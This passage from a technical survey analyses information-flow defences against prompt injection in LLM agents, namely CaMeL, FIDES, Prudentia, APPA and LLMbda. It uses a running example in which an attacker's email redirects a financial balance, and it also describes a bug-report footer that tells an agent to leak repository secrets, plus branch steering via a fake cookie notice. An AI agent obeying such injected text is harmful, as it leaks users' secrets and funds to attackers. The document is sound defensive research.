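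These faults don't let an attacker write arbitrary steps into the first plan. An attacker can exploit the untaken branch only if the privileged model writes a program with the right structure, which is unlikely for a simple reply to a supplier. But when tracking fails, the policy uses the wrong label and raises no approval request, so even a careful user has no chance to refuse. There is also no proof that CaMeL's tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues report that its developers describe formalisation as a "crucial direction" for future work.

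### Which reading CaMeL meets

CaMeL comes closest to the endorsed-request reading. Its privileged model selects which values may come from outside text before anyone reads that text, which resembles deciding in advance what to endorse. In the supplier program, the attacker's message can affect the request only through the address.

This would count as the endorsed-request reading only if CaMeL treated the use of the address as an endorsement planned in advance. CaMeL instead leaves the address untrusted until a policy fails, and any approval then happens in a branch that depends on untrusted data, which the 2017 typing rules would reject. The privileged model would also have to write the plan from the request alone, without seeing error messages from earlier attempts. The labels would have to cover untaken branches and string templates, and no call to the quarantined model could combine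 secrets with an attacker's text.

Even with all of this in place, the attacker would receive the balance if the user approved the wrong address, which qualified robustness permits.

A different program for the same request would give a stronger guarantee:

```
address = look_up_address("supplier list", "supplier")
balance = read_balance("finance folder", "supplier")
send_email(to=address, body="We owe you " + balance)
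```

This program takes the address from the company's records, so it meets the strict reading. But the user only asked for a reply to the supplier's email. The privileged model could reasonably have written either program, and CaMeL does not require it to choose the safer one.

CaMeL can also support the trusted-user reading if the tracking works and the user knows the supplier's real address. The user's job is easier than in RTBAS because the attacker can change only a few specific parts of the request.

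### Asking before the agent reads anything

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. This changes when the system can usefully ask for approval. A policy can refer to a tool for sending email because the tool has a clear meaning, but a click on a point of the screen might open a menu or delete a file. They therefore left out CaMeL's policies, so the system never asks for approval because of a policy failure.

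They note that a user could inspect and approve the plan before it runs. A request to approve the plan meets the strict reading, because the plan depends only on what the user asked for, but it would be hard to review. The privileged model cannot see the screen and has to prepare for many possible situations, so the average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches.

Approving the plan also doesn't determine what its steps will do. Many plans include a step that looks for a cookie notice and dismisses it. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to a site the attacker chose. They call this branch steering: the attacker uses false information to guide the agent along a path that the plan already contains. A user who approved the plan would have approved the click without knowing that the notice would be an advertisement.

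COBRA, the system presented in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), asks the user a more specific question at the planning stage. If a task needs a security-critical value that the user has not given and that no source authorised by the plan can establish, COBRA asks the user to supply it before reading any untrusted content. It trusts the answer for that request only.

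In the supplier case, COBRA could ask where to send the balance before it opened the inbox. The attacker's message could not change the question or suggest an answer on the screen. But a user who does not remember the address might open the inbox to look for it and copy the one in the attacker's message. COBRA would then treat the attacker's address as trusted because the user had typed it.

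## 2025 and 2026: FIDES and approval after a rule violation

CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads any outside data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published in May 2025, plans one step at a time, as most agents do, so what it reads at one step can change what it does next. To limit this, FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model until the model requests it. An attacker's influence therefore depends heavily on whether the model reads that data.

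### Hiding untrusted results from the planner

At each step, the *planner* in FIDES queries the language model, calls a tool, or finishes with a reply. It also keeps a label for its context, meaning everything the model has seen so far. This label starts as trusted and public and serves as the pc label for each tool call the model proposes.

If a tool returns data that would raise the context's label, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so an email's trusted date may stay visible while its subject and body become variables. The model can then do three things with a variable:

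- It can pass the variable to a tool unseen, and FIDES fills in the contents just before the call.
- It can have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents. The answer goes into a new variable.
- It can inspect the variable. The contents then enter the context, and the context takes on their label for the rest of the task.

A call therefore has one label for the decision to make it and a separate label for each argument. A trusted decision can come with an untrusted argument.

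Many tasks do not require the planner to inspect the data it handles. To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner can make the same tool calls whatever the emails contain. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-independent. In a data-dependent task, such as creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request, the planner needs some information about the emails before it can choose a step.

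A model can still learn something about messages whose text is hidden from it. In one of the paper's worked examples, the user asks the agent to add Alice to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The model sees only variable names in place of the messages, but it counts them and adds Alice to an empty channel. Anyone who can post in a channel can change the count, and so change which channel Alice is added to, while the context stays trusted.

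### The supplier's address in a trusted context

For the supplier request, FIDES might take the same four steps as the CaMeL program, though it would choose them one at a time. The emails and the address stay in variables, so the attacker's words never reach the planning model. As in CaMeL, the attacker can change the address but not the choice of tools.

Costa and colleagues' basic rule for consequential calls would block this email, because the rule requires trusted arguments and the address is untrusted. A looser version could require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body, which suits tasks such as forwarding a summary.

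The policies in the paper's experiments were looser, because they ignored whether the arguments were trusted:

| The call runs if | Example |
|---|---|
| the decision is trusted | sending money |
| the recipients may read the data, or the decision is trusted | sending an email |
| the recipients may read the data, and the decision is trusted | adding people to a calendar event |

Under the email policy, the planner's decision to send is trusted, so the balance goes to the attacker's address. FIDES doesn't block the email or prompt anyone for approval. A payment to an account number taken from an email would go through in the same way.

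Costa and colleagues describe the policy for email as robust declassification. They reason that a release to someone who isn't allowed to read the data can happen only in a trusted context, so one can assume it is intentional. But the user intended to send the balance to the supplier, and the attacker chose who received it, so the system fails the four-run test.

The 2006 typing rules would have caught this. Sending a secret to the address held in a variable amounts to branching on that variable, because its value determines who receives the secret. If the variable is untrusted, the pc label inside the branch is untrusted too, and the compiler rejects the declassification. Checking only the label on the decision to make the call misses this branch, because it is inside the call's argument.

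### When the planner reads the email

If the planner inspects the emails, perhaps because the user said "deal with whatever the supplier needs", the attacker's full text enters the context before the model selects its next call. The injected text can then determine which tool the model calls as well as the arguments. This lets the attacker add the cash position to the draft or have a thank-you note sent only if cash is low, both of which CaMeL's fixed plan prevents.

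| What the planner has seen | Can the attacker choose the next tool? | Can the attacker choose the arguments? |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL: only the user's request | only between branches already in the plan | those the plan takes from the emails |
| FIDES: variable names | only through visible details, such as the number of emails | those the planner takes from the emails |
| FIDES: one yes-or-no answer about the emails | between two ways of continuing | those the planner takes from the emails |
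| FIDES: the emails themselves | yes | yes |

FIDES compensates for this exposure by refusing more calls. The context is now untrusted, so payments fail the policy check, and so does any email to someone who isn't allowed to read its contents. In the paper's general algorithm, a violation stops the run. In the experiments, FIDES blocked the call and reported this to the model, which could try something else. Neither version asks the user, so a user can't approve the attacker's request by mistake.

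The attacker can still trigger calls that the policy permits. In the experiments, an agent with an untrusted context could post a Slack message containing no links if everyone in the channel was allowed to read its contents. It could also create a calendar entry with no other participants.

### How much a yes-or-no answer can steer

FIDES lets the planner restrict the quarantined model's answer to a Boolean (yes or no) or an item from a fixed list, so the planner can learn whether an email requests a meeting without being exposed to the email's full text. Constrained decoding prevents any other output. FIDES also includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject untrusted text. Costa and colleagues present this as a way to endorse or declassify small values, since a Boolean carries at most one bit.

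If the model is deterministic and the rest of the planner's input is fixed, one Boolean can lead to at most two continuations. After *k* Booleans there are at most 2*ᵏ*, and an answer from a list of *n* items allows at most *n*. An attacker who controls the answers can only choose among these continuations.

The limit doesn't restrict how much harm each outcome does. In another of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to check a hotel in Paris and book it for four nights if its rating is above 4. Someone who plants a review telling the quarantined model to answer "yes" needs only one bit to get the hotel booked. If the user has told the assistant to send the order history whenever the supplier disputes the balance, one bit can be enough to make the assistant propose releasing the whole history.

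A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a whole value. Sixteen are enough to identify a balance in whole euros from 0 to 65,535. Foerster and colleagues met this problem when they adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer. Their planner needed to see Booleans to work, but it could eventually recover everything in a variable by querying it repeatedly. They capped the number of steps and let the planner reuse a variable at most five times. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish 32 cases, which would still narrow the balance in this example to a range of about 2,000 euros.

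*MAS-Guard* (2026), which tests protections for groups of cooperating agents, also lets the planner in its version of FIDES see only Booleans and items from fixed lists. Larger values stay hidden until the agent delivers its final result.

Transparent endorsement also applies to short answers. A system may endorse a Boolean derived only from the supplier's email, but not one derived from both the email and the finance folder.

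Suppose the planner gives the quarantined model the attacker's message and the folder together and asks, "Does this request match our records?" The assistant will acknowledge the message if the answer is yes. The message contains an instruction to answer "yes" only if the company's cash position is below 100,000 euros. The acknowledgement then reveals whether it is. A policy that accepts every Boolean would allow this mauling, while one that also checks the rest of the label could refuse it.

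### The secrecy guarantee and the AgentDojo results

The secrecy guarantee that Costa and colleagues state for their label tracking covers explicit flows only. Let *g* be the overall effect of one particular sequence of steps on the data that tools read and write. Write *d₁* ~ *d₂* when two sets of starting data have the same public values and may differ in their secrets. *Explicit secrecy* requires that

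*d₁* ~ *d₂* implies *g*(*d₁*) ~ *g*(*d₂*).

Unlike noninterference, this condition applies the same steps to both sets of data, even if the second set would have led the agent to take different ones. So an agent that sends the thank-you note only when cash is low satisfies the condition, as neither sequence of steps copies a secret. The agent model also leaves out timing and assumes that the language model always gives the same response to the same input. Costa and colleagues accept these gaps because full noninterference would be too restrictive.

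Even with trusted arguments, FIDES doesn't provide the full guarantee of robust declassification, because DECL, the 2017 rule for declassification, requires the pc label to be public as well as trusted. A FIDES planner that has read the finance folder has a secret context, so its decision to send an email may reveal something about the folder.

On AgentDojo, a basic agent with no policies carried out 152 injected instructions. FIDES with its policies switched off carried out 21, mostly because nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a variable and then following the instructions in it. With policies on, no attack that Costa and colleagues count as a real injection succeeded. The attacks were instructions to make a series of tool calls chosen by the attacker, so they were a poor test of whether an attacker could change one address in an otherwise correct call.

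The policies cost the basic agent much more than they cost FIDES. These are the percentages of tasks that each agent completed with policies on and no attack:

| Tasks | Basic agent, GPT-4o | FIDES, GPT-4o | Basic agent, o1 | FIDES, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Messaging | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

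FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher on average with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, a model trained to reason at length. Many of its failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment that follows. The tested planner did not use constrained decoding, so these results provide no evidence about relabelling Booleans.

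### Approval in Microsoft's Agent Framework

Blocking a legitimate payment frustrates users, and the obvious remedy is to let them override the block. FIDES is now an experimental feature of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's security documentation, FIDES blocks a tool call that violates a rule by default, but a developer can change one setting so that it prompts the user for approval instead. The user then sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block, and can allow the call.

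The documentation includes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports in a public code repository. The attacker files an ordinary-looking report with a footer claiming that a maintainer has authorised access to the repository's secrets. The footer tells the agent to read a file of passwords and keys and post the contents as a comment. In this configuration, the developer has turned off the hiding of untrusted text, so the model reads the footer and may obey it. The policy allows the model to read the file, and reading it makes the context private. The comment would be public, so the policy blocks it. Because the developer has turned on approval, the system then asks the user whether to post the comment.

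At that point the injected text has determined the tool, the file and the contents of the comment. The user sees a request to post a comment, which is one of the agent's normal jobs, along with a warning about a private label. If the user approves, the attacker can read the secrets. If the bug report had been harmless, the agent would not have made this request and no secrets would have been released, so the agent fails the four-run test for any user who might approve.

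By default, the framework hides untrusted text, including the footer, from the main model. But the agent has a tool for revealing hidden variables, and the framework always permits its use. Once the agent reveals the bug report, the attacker can again influence which request appears.

The label in the request would not help the user much in the supplier case. The framework limits the data each tool may send, for example to "public" data. An email with the balance exceeds that limit whether it goes to the supplier or to the attacker, and the tool name and label are the same for both. To tell the two apart, the user would have to see the address and know the right one. Microsoft acknowledges that these approvals are coarse and plans to explain more clearly why a request appeared.

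Microsoft's sample policy for Teams, whose warning about declassification appeared earlier, also reverses the classical rule. Microsoft presents it as robust declassification and states that declassifying "can't be triggered by a prompt injection". The policy makes three checks in order:

1. If the context is trusted, it sends the message without asking.
2. If everyone in the channel may read the message, it sends the message without asking.
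3. Otherwise, it asks the user.

The user is therefore always asked to approve a release in an untrusted context, but the injection can cause that request. Robust declassification forbids such a release, while the policy lets the user decide. The first check also covers only the context, so it would accept a channel name from an untrusted variable.

### Which reading FIDES meets

FIDES comes closest to the strict reading when it blocks violations and requires trusted arguments for every consequential call. An email can then stop the agent, but it can't make the agent release data to a new address. This holds only if the policy makes no exception for Booleans and the labels cover details such as the number of messages. Even then, data can leak through control flow, which explicit secrecy ignores.

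A policy that accepts a Boolean roughly meets the endorsed-request reading. Whoever writes the policy decides in advance that an outsider may choose between two continuations, a much clearer decision than letting an email into the context. To meet the reading fully, FIDES would have to restrict addresses and other arguments in the same way, and refuse Booleans derived from both secrets and untrusted text.

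The version that asks for approval after a rule violation meets neither reading once the planner has inspected an email. It relies on the user to recognise a bad request, and its requests vary more with the attacker's text than CaMeL's do.

### Planning to avoid requests

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, try to reduce the number of approval requests. They argue that earlier tests made label-based systems look worse than they are because the tests compared agents that never ask the user with undefended agents that would need a person to watch them in practice. Their agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES whose model knows the labels and policies. Before Prudentia inspects a variable, it has to write down why it needs to and which calls will follow.

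Besides approving calls, a Prudentia user can endorse the contents of a variable, which then enter the context as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential call, where one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) singles out this distinction between permission to trust data and approval of an action.

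In tests on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues counted the requests that arose in successfully completed tasks:

| Model | Requests, FIDES | Requests, Prudentia | Tasks completed without a request, FIDES | Tasks completed without a request, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 23.8 | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 18.8 | 16.4 | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 36.8 | 19.2 | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |

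The gain was largest with GPT-5. With that model, an agent that asked before every consequential call made 52 requests. With GPT-4o, the added knowledge worsened results on both measures, though Prudentia completed slightly more tasks overall.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia stopped every attack without asking the user for approval. The two user tasks were to post a comment and to upvote a post, and neither requires reading what other people have written.

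No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests by running the agents without attacks. They assumed that a user would approve the calls in tasks that succeeded and reject any call caused by an injection. The results therefore show how often Prudentia would interrupt a user, but not whether the user would be safe.

### Do fewer requests mean less influence?

Prudentia reduces an attacker's influence when it doesn't inspect a variable that FIDES would have inspected without good reason. Any text injected into that variable then stays out of the model's context and can't cause the model to propose a call.

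Endorsement also lets Prudentia prompt the user earlier. It can ask "Do you trust this email?" while the agent's context is still trusted, so the email's wording doesn't determine whether the question appears. This is better than asking inside a branch that the attacker has already influenced, but the user still has to judge text that the attacker may have written.

But a "yes" to that question makes the whole email trusted, including any instruction the user overlooked, and the context stays trusted afterwards. Prudentia uses the same policies as the FIDES experiments, under which a trusted decision is enough to send an email to anyone. If the user endorses the attacker's message, the agent can follow it and send out the cash position without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a general option to declassify data because they thought users should judge each release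 in its own situation. Under these policies, endorsing an email can have much the same effect as declassifying data.

Another problem is that Prudentia's instructions tell the model to seek endorsement only if it expects to make more than one consequential call after inspecting a variable. Otherwise it should inspect without endorsement, because approving a single call takes the user no more effort than endorsing the data. All the hidden variables then enter the context at once. Replying to a supplier involves one consequential call, so if the model decides it must read the emails, it reads the attacker's message too, and the message can change which call the model then asks the user to approve.

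The plan with the fewest approval requests has a worse outcome. The main model leaves the emails hidden, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the balance there. The main model's decision is trusted and the policy ignores the label on the address, so the attacker gets the balance without the user being asked to approve anything. Here Prudentia reduces the number of requests, but the release depends on untrusted data as much as before. If the policy required a trusted recipient, the user would again be asked for approval, and the request would contain the attacker's address.

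Prudentia also cannot use COBRA's solution of asking the user for the address before reading anything untrusted, because Prudentia's instructions forbid the model to ask the user for clarification.

Kolluri and colleagues point out that software decides when to ask the user for approval, using labels that an attacker can't alter. An attacker therefore can't skip a request that the policy requires, but can still cause one by injecting an instruction that makes the model propose a call that breaks the policy. They leave the design of the approval dialogs to future work and suggest showing where the data came from.

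### How APPA recovers from a blocked call

*APPA*, the July 2026 design in which an authority rules on one exact call, treats a block as something the agent may be able to repair. Labels only become more restrictive as an agent reads, so reading more can never make a forbidden release acceptable. When a call fails, APPA's software searches a finite set of approved remedies and lists those that would work:

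- The agent can first complete a missing step that the policy requires, such as a prior check.
- It can ask an authority for a ruling on the call. The authority may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.
- It can apply an approved transformation, such as removing personal details from the text.
- It can move a risky read into a *child branch*, a temporary copy of the conversation. The main conversation sees only what comes back.

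The main agent fixes the form of the child's answer before the child reads anything untrusted, for instance a ticket number and a severity level from a list. This resembles FIDES's constrained answers. *APPA* states that a child under an attacker's influence can still return a false value of the right form, and that checking the form doesn't make the value trusted or public. Whoever deploys the system has to decide whether to treat the value as trusted.

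The remedies let an agent do much more. In a test of 20 simulated corporate tasks, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs, compared with 35% without the list of remedies and 56.5% without child branches. No attack succeeded against any of these versions.

*APPA* also reports that attacks on two FIDES configurations built with Microsoft's framework succeeded in 26% to 35% of runs on the same tasks. Those configurations lacked several rules that the tasks were designed to test, such as rules about exact recipients and the order of steps. The comparison therefore shows the value of more detailed policies but gives little evidence about FIDES's method of tracking labels.

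Untrusted data can affect the recovery because the language model proposes the call that fails and influences which of the listed remedies the agent tries. If the model has read the attacker's message, it may propose sending the balance to the attacker's address and then choose to ask the user for a ruling, even though another remedy would have removed the balance from the email. A ruling covers only that one call, but approving it is enough to release the balance.

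The attacker can't forge a ruling or widen an authority's mandate, which is a limit set in advance on what that authority may approve. A mandate can restrict recipients, so a company could let the user approve releasing a balance only to addresses on its supplier list. A request to send the balance to the attacker's address would then fail even if the user approved it.

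## 2026: LLMbda, an agent language with provable limits on endorsement

CaMeL leaves an address from an email untrusted until a policy refuses it, and the policies in the FIDES experiments ignored the address's label. An agent could instead follow a plan that was written before it read the email and that already contains the endorsement. In February, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presented a programming language for agents. In the July revision, which also reports their tests of CaMeL, Garby and colleagues prove limits on what an endorsement in this language can affect.

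### Conversations inside the program

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language whose programs consist of functions. It adds a conversation with a language model, which is a list of messages that the program can extend or discard:

- A *prompt* adds a message to the conversation, gets the model's reply and runs the reply as code. The reply may be a plain value, such as a number, or a whole function.
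- *Fork* runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation and then discards the copy.
- *Clear* empties the conversation.

Every value has a label, and code the model writes runs under the conversation's label. So if the model has read the attacker's message, everything its code computes is untrusted.

CaMeL and FIDES build the split between a privileged and a quarantined model into their architecture. In LLMbda, a programmer gets the same split by forking the conversation, clearing the copy and prompting the model there. For the supplier, the program might begin like this in outline:

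```
emails  = search_inbox("supplier")
address = fork (clear, then prompt "Find the reply address: " + emails)
chosen  = endorse address
```

The model receives only the emails and the question, and its answer is untrusted. The main conversation stays trusted because only the copy contained the emails. The last line changes the integrity half of the address's label but not the address itself. Tools check labels with an *assertion*, which stops the program if a label is unacceptable. A payment tool that asserts that the recipient is trusted would refuse `address` and accept `chosen`.

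The tracking also covers branches that the program doesn't take, where CaMeL's tracking failed. Suppose a program tells the model to remember that *x* is false, sends "Set x = true" only if some secret is true, and then asks for *x*. LLMbda stops the run when it reaches the second message, because a decision based on a secret may not change a public conversation. Raising the conversation's label to secret instead would not be enough, because when the secret is false, the program never reaches the second message and the conversation would still be public.

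### What the noninterference theorem concedes

The main theorem concerns an observer who can see only values with certain labels, such as public ones. If two starting states look the same to that observer, the results do too, apart from the concessions below. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during the run. It holds however the software turns replies into code, so an attacker can't escape the tracking by making the model write something strange.

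This is stronger than the secrecy guarantee for FIDES, which doesn't stop an agent from sending a thank-you note only when the company's cash is low. In LLMbda, code from a model that has read the finance folder runs under a secret pc label. Even a thank-you note with fixed wording is then secret, so an email tool that checks who may read the message will refuse to send it to an outsider.

The guarantee is *probabilistic* because a language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The theorem compares the probabilities of each result rather than the results of two particular runs. It assumes the probabilities depend only on the current conversation. A model service that retained text from a discarded copy would break that assumption.

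The guarantee is also *termination-insensitive*, which means that a secret may affect whether the program produces a result at all. Suppose an assistant answers a supplier with either "received" or "pending", and the company's cash position affects whether the run finishes:

| Cash position | "received" | "pending" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| low | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The theorem allows two sets of probabilities if a third set, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every answer. Here the third set can be 0.6 and 0.4. If "received" had a probability of 0.9 when cash was low, the third set would need values of at least 0.9 and 0.4. These add up to 1.3, so the theorem rules out any LLMbda program that behaves this way.

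The permitted case still leaks, since a supplier who gets no answer knows that cash is low. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on such leaks. Half the sum of the differences between the two sets of answer probabilities can't exceed the average probability of getting no answer. Both values are 0.2 here. If the program always finishes, the two sets must be identical.

The limit applies to a single run. CaMeL's retry loop lets an attacker collect one bit after another because the tracking does not cover the loop. An LLMbda program can contain its own retry loop, which the theorem then covers. However, software that repeatedly restarted the whole program could bring the problem back.

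The proof replaces each run with a simplified one. As soon as a computation's label becomes invisible to the observer, the simplified run skips the computation and uses an empty value. The simplified run never uses the secret, so its probabilities are the same for both starting states. It is also at least as likely as the real run to reach each visible result, so its probabilities are the third set the theorem needs.

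Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and also wrote the interpreter in Lean, so the theorems apply to the software that calls the model. The theory treats tools and data sources as part of the program, but a real mailbox or bank is outside the program. Whoever writes the tools must also label incoming data correctly and put assertions before every sensitive action.

### Endorsement and secrecy

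An endorsement deliberately lets untrusted data affect trusted data, so the integrity half of noninterference no longer holds. The secrecy half still holds, by a theorem called *insulated noninterference*. Secrets don't affect public outputs, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker supplies and whatever the program endorses, with the same exception for runs that don't finish.

The theorem depends on keeping the two halves of a label independent. If a program endorses a secret password, for example, the password stays secret.

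This guarantee suits an agent that endorses an account number and pays a bill, but the supplier task also requires declassifying the balance. Garby and colleagues note that one can swap the roles of confidentiality and integrity to get a language that allows declassification and still guarantees integrity. But the theorem protects only the half of the label that the program never downgrades. If the program can downgrade both halves, the theorem guarantees nothing. Insulated noninterference therefore doesn't replace nonmalleable information flow, which was designed for programs that need both kinds of downgrade.

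LLMbda also has no rule for transparent endorsement. A program may endorse a draft that is both secret and untrusted, even if the attacker used a message to tell the model what to put in it. The endorsement can't leak the secret while the draft stays secret. But if a designer added declassification without further restrictions, the attack on the 2017 password checker would work again.

### An endorsement under untrusted control

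In the tests, the planning model writes endorsements into its code, so an attacker might try to make it write code that endorses the attacker's account number.

LLMbda's basic protection is that the result of an endorsement can't be more trusted than the pc label. Consider this line, where an outsider supplied `flag`:

```
if flag then endorse account else nothing
```

The branch depends on untrusted data, so its pc label is untrusted. The endorsement runs, but the account number stays as untrusted as before, and the payment tool still rejects it. The same applies to code from a model that has read the attacker's message. The 2017 typing rules reject such an endorsement before the program runs, while LLMbda lets it run without effect.

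Garby and colleagues call this a partial answer, because it limits each endorsement separately and an attacker may be able to chain several together. For instance:

1. A quarantined model summarises the attacker's message, and the summary repeats the instructions in it.
2. The program endorses the summary, perhaps because the planner only meant to use it as a subject line.
3. The program includes the summary in a prompt that asks the main model for code. The summary now counts as trusted, so the main conversation stays trusted too.
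4. The model follows the instructions and writes code that endorses the attacker's account number and pays it.

The code in the last step runs under a trusted pc label, so its endorsement takes full effect. The program endorsed one piece of text, and the attacker used that text to obtain another endorsement that was not in the original plan.

### The endorsed bit

To block such chains, Garby and colleagues add an *endorsed bit* to the integrity half of the label. The bit is set on data that became trusted through an endorsement, but not on data that was always trusted. Joining labels keeps the bit set, so it is also set on anything the program computes from endorsed data.

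Generated code may no longer use the plain endorse instruction. It has to call a wrapper that does two things:

```
assert that the value has no endorsed bit
endorse the value and add the endorsed bit
```

In the example, the summary gets the mark in step 2. When the program puts the summary into a prompt, the conversation gets the mark, and so does the pc label of the code that the model writes. Every value in that code then has the mark, even an account number that nobody has endorsed. The assertion fails in step 4, and the program stops before it pays.

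Tools have to change slightly so that their checks for trusted data also accept data marked as endorsed. A designer could use the mark to set stricter rules, for instance by allowing endorsed text in a subject line but requiring an account number that was always trusted.

The program can't use a condition in place of the assertion, endorsing the value if it is unmarked and otherwise continuing without endorsing. In LLMbda, the result of a label test takes on the label that the test uses as its limit. Here the limit must admit untrusted and secret values, so the result is itself untrusted and secret. A branch that depends on that result has an untrusted pc label, so an endorsement inside it has no effect.

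An assertion has no branches. It either stops the program or lets it continue with the same pc label. A forbidden endorsement therefore ends the whole run, which an attacker might exploit to keep the agent from finishing its task. Garby and colleagues say that letting the program continue after a forbidden endorsement would require a new language instruction, and that insulated noninterference might no longer hold with it.

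### Endorsing one of a few values

The other restriction limits how much an attacker can choose. FIDES lets a policy accept small values such as Booleans, and LLMbda can enforce a similar limit with a fixed list. Suppose the supplier may ask for any of four things:

```
choices = ["balance", "order history", "last invoice", "payment date"]
copy = endorse request
if copy is in choices then copy else request
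```

If the email contains a request for the order history, the program gets a trusted "order history". If it contains a request for the cash position, the program gets the original request back, still untrusted, and any tool that requires trusted input rejects it.

The program endorses a copy of the untrusted request before comparing it with the list, and releases the copy only if the list contains it. If the program compared the untrusted request first, the branch would have an untrusted pc label and, as before, the endorsement would have no effect. The list also has to be fixed in advance, because an attacker who could add to it could get any request through.

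Garby and colleagues give the limit as log₂ *n* bits of influence per endorsement, where *n* is the number of values on the list. For four values this is 2 bits. The program may also behave differently when the request isn't on the list, which makes five outcomes, or about 2.3 bits. They have not yet proved a formal bound. A limit on bits also doesn't limit the harm, as with FIDES's Booleans.

### Two programs with the same output

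Neither wrapper comes with a definition of the property it is meant to enforce. Garby and colleagues use the name robust endorsement for the requirement that untrusted data can't decide whether an endorsement happens. They admit they have no precise definition of it in terms of what programs do, and argue that a program's final output isn't enough to define it.

Their argument compares two programs, where *a* is an untrusted yes-or-no value and *b* is another untrusted value:

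| Program | If *a* is yes | If *a* is no |
|---|---|---|
| Nested: if endorse(*a*) then endorse(*b*) else nothing | *b*, trusted | nothing |
| Single: endorse(if *a* then *b* else nothing) | *b*, trusted | nothing |

The two programs' outputs and labels always match, so a definition based only on final outputs can't distinguish them. But in the nested program, the attacker's choice of *a* determines whether the program endorses *b*, while the single program performs exactly one endorsement whatever *a* is. The endorsed bit distinguishes the two. When *a* is yes, the nested program's branch has the mark in its pc label, so the wrapper stops the program before it endorses *b*, whereas the single program runs normally.

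One response is to count each endorsement as something an observer can see, as the 2017 definition of nonmalleable information flow does. Garby and colleagues consider one principled way to do this, which is to track what an observer of trusted data knows and require that the observer learn something new only at an endorsement. But they believe this approach fails once programs make random choices. For example, a program might endorse a perfectly encrypted message, from which the observer learns nothing, and later release the key. The observer then learns the message, although no endorsement happens at that moment.

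The difference between the two programs is easier to see if each endorsement is a question to the user. An outsider's email determines whether the user gets a second question in the nested program, whereas the user always gets one in the single program. The user can tell the programs apart even though the agent's final output is the same, which is a good reason for a definition for approvals to count the requests themselves as outputs.

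Kanniwadi and Myers's definitions match each real attacker with a weaker one and depend only on outputs and leaks. They cover robust declassification, transparent endorsement and nonmalleable information flow, but not robust endorsement.

Counting requests as outputs would not fill the gap, because neither condition separates the two programs when *a* and *b* are both public. Both programs satisfy the paper's definition of nonmalleable information flow, which is too lenient because the weaker attacker may still supply any value that the program endorses. By choosing *a*, that attacker can make the second question appear too. Both programs fail the new definition of robust declassification, which is too strict because it doesn't let the attacker affect trusted outputs at all.

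Kanniwadi and Myers's definitions also assume that the program makes no random choices. They point out that the definitions still cover attackers who choose at random, since such an attacker is a mixture of predictable ones. But the definitions don't cover an agent, because its own steps depend on replies sampled from a language model. LLMbda's interpreter can treat those replies as entries in a table filled at random in advance, and once the table is filled, the program itself is predictable. That might make it possible to combine the two approaches, but neither paper tries to.

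### Randori on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues tested LLMbda with an agent called Randori. Its planning model first writes code for the user's task and tries it on made-up data. In this practice phase, reading a file returns a placeholder and sending money does nothing. The model can correct its mistakes without seeing any outside text, so failed attempts don't make the conversation untrusted. The model then writes a final plan, including any endorsements, and the agent runs that plan on the real data.

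These are the numbers of AgentDojo banking tasks that each agent completed without attacks, out of 48 attempts:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 | 36 | 31 |
| Randori, no endorsements | not tested | 30 | 26 |
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 | not tested | 34 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 | not tested | 18 |

Randori did about as well as CaMeL without policies. With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points either way, so the small differences mean little.

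The large gap between Randori and CaMeL with policies is harder to interpret. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 13 more tasks than CaMeL, and it still completed 8 more when it couldn't endorse anything. Endorsement therefore explains less than half of the gap. Randori's policies are also looser than CaMeL's. For example, its tool for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient.

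Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The rate is low in large part because 873 of the runs used attacks that the plan alone should stop. Both successes came from the same combination of task and attack, on which Randori ran nine times, three with each model. As in one of the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL, the user asked the agent to make a payment based on a file that the attacker had changed. Both times, GPT-5.2 was the planning model, its plan endorsed the file's contents, and the agent paid the attacker.

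Without endorsement, the payment tool would have refused the attacker's request, but it would have refused a genuine bill as well.

### The user's delegation

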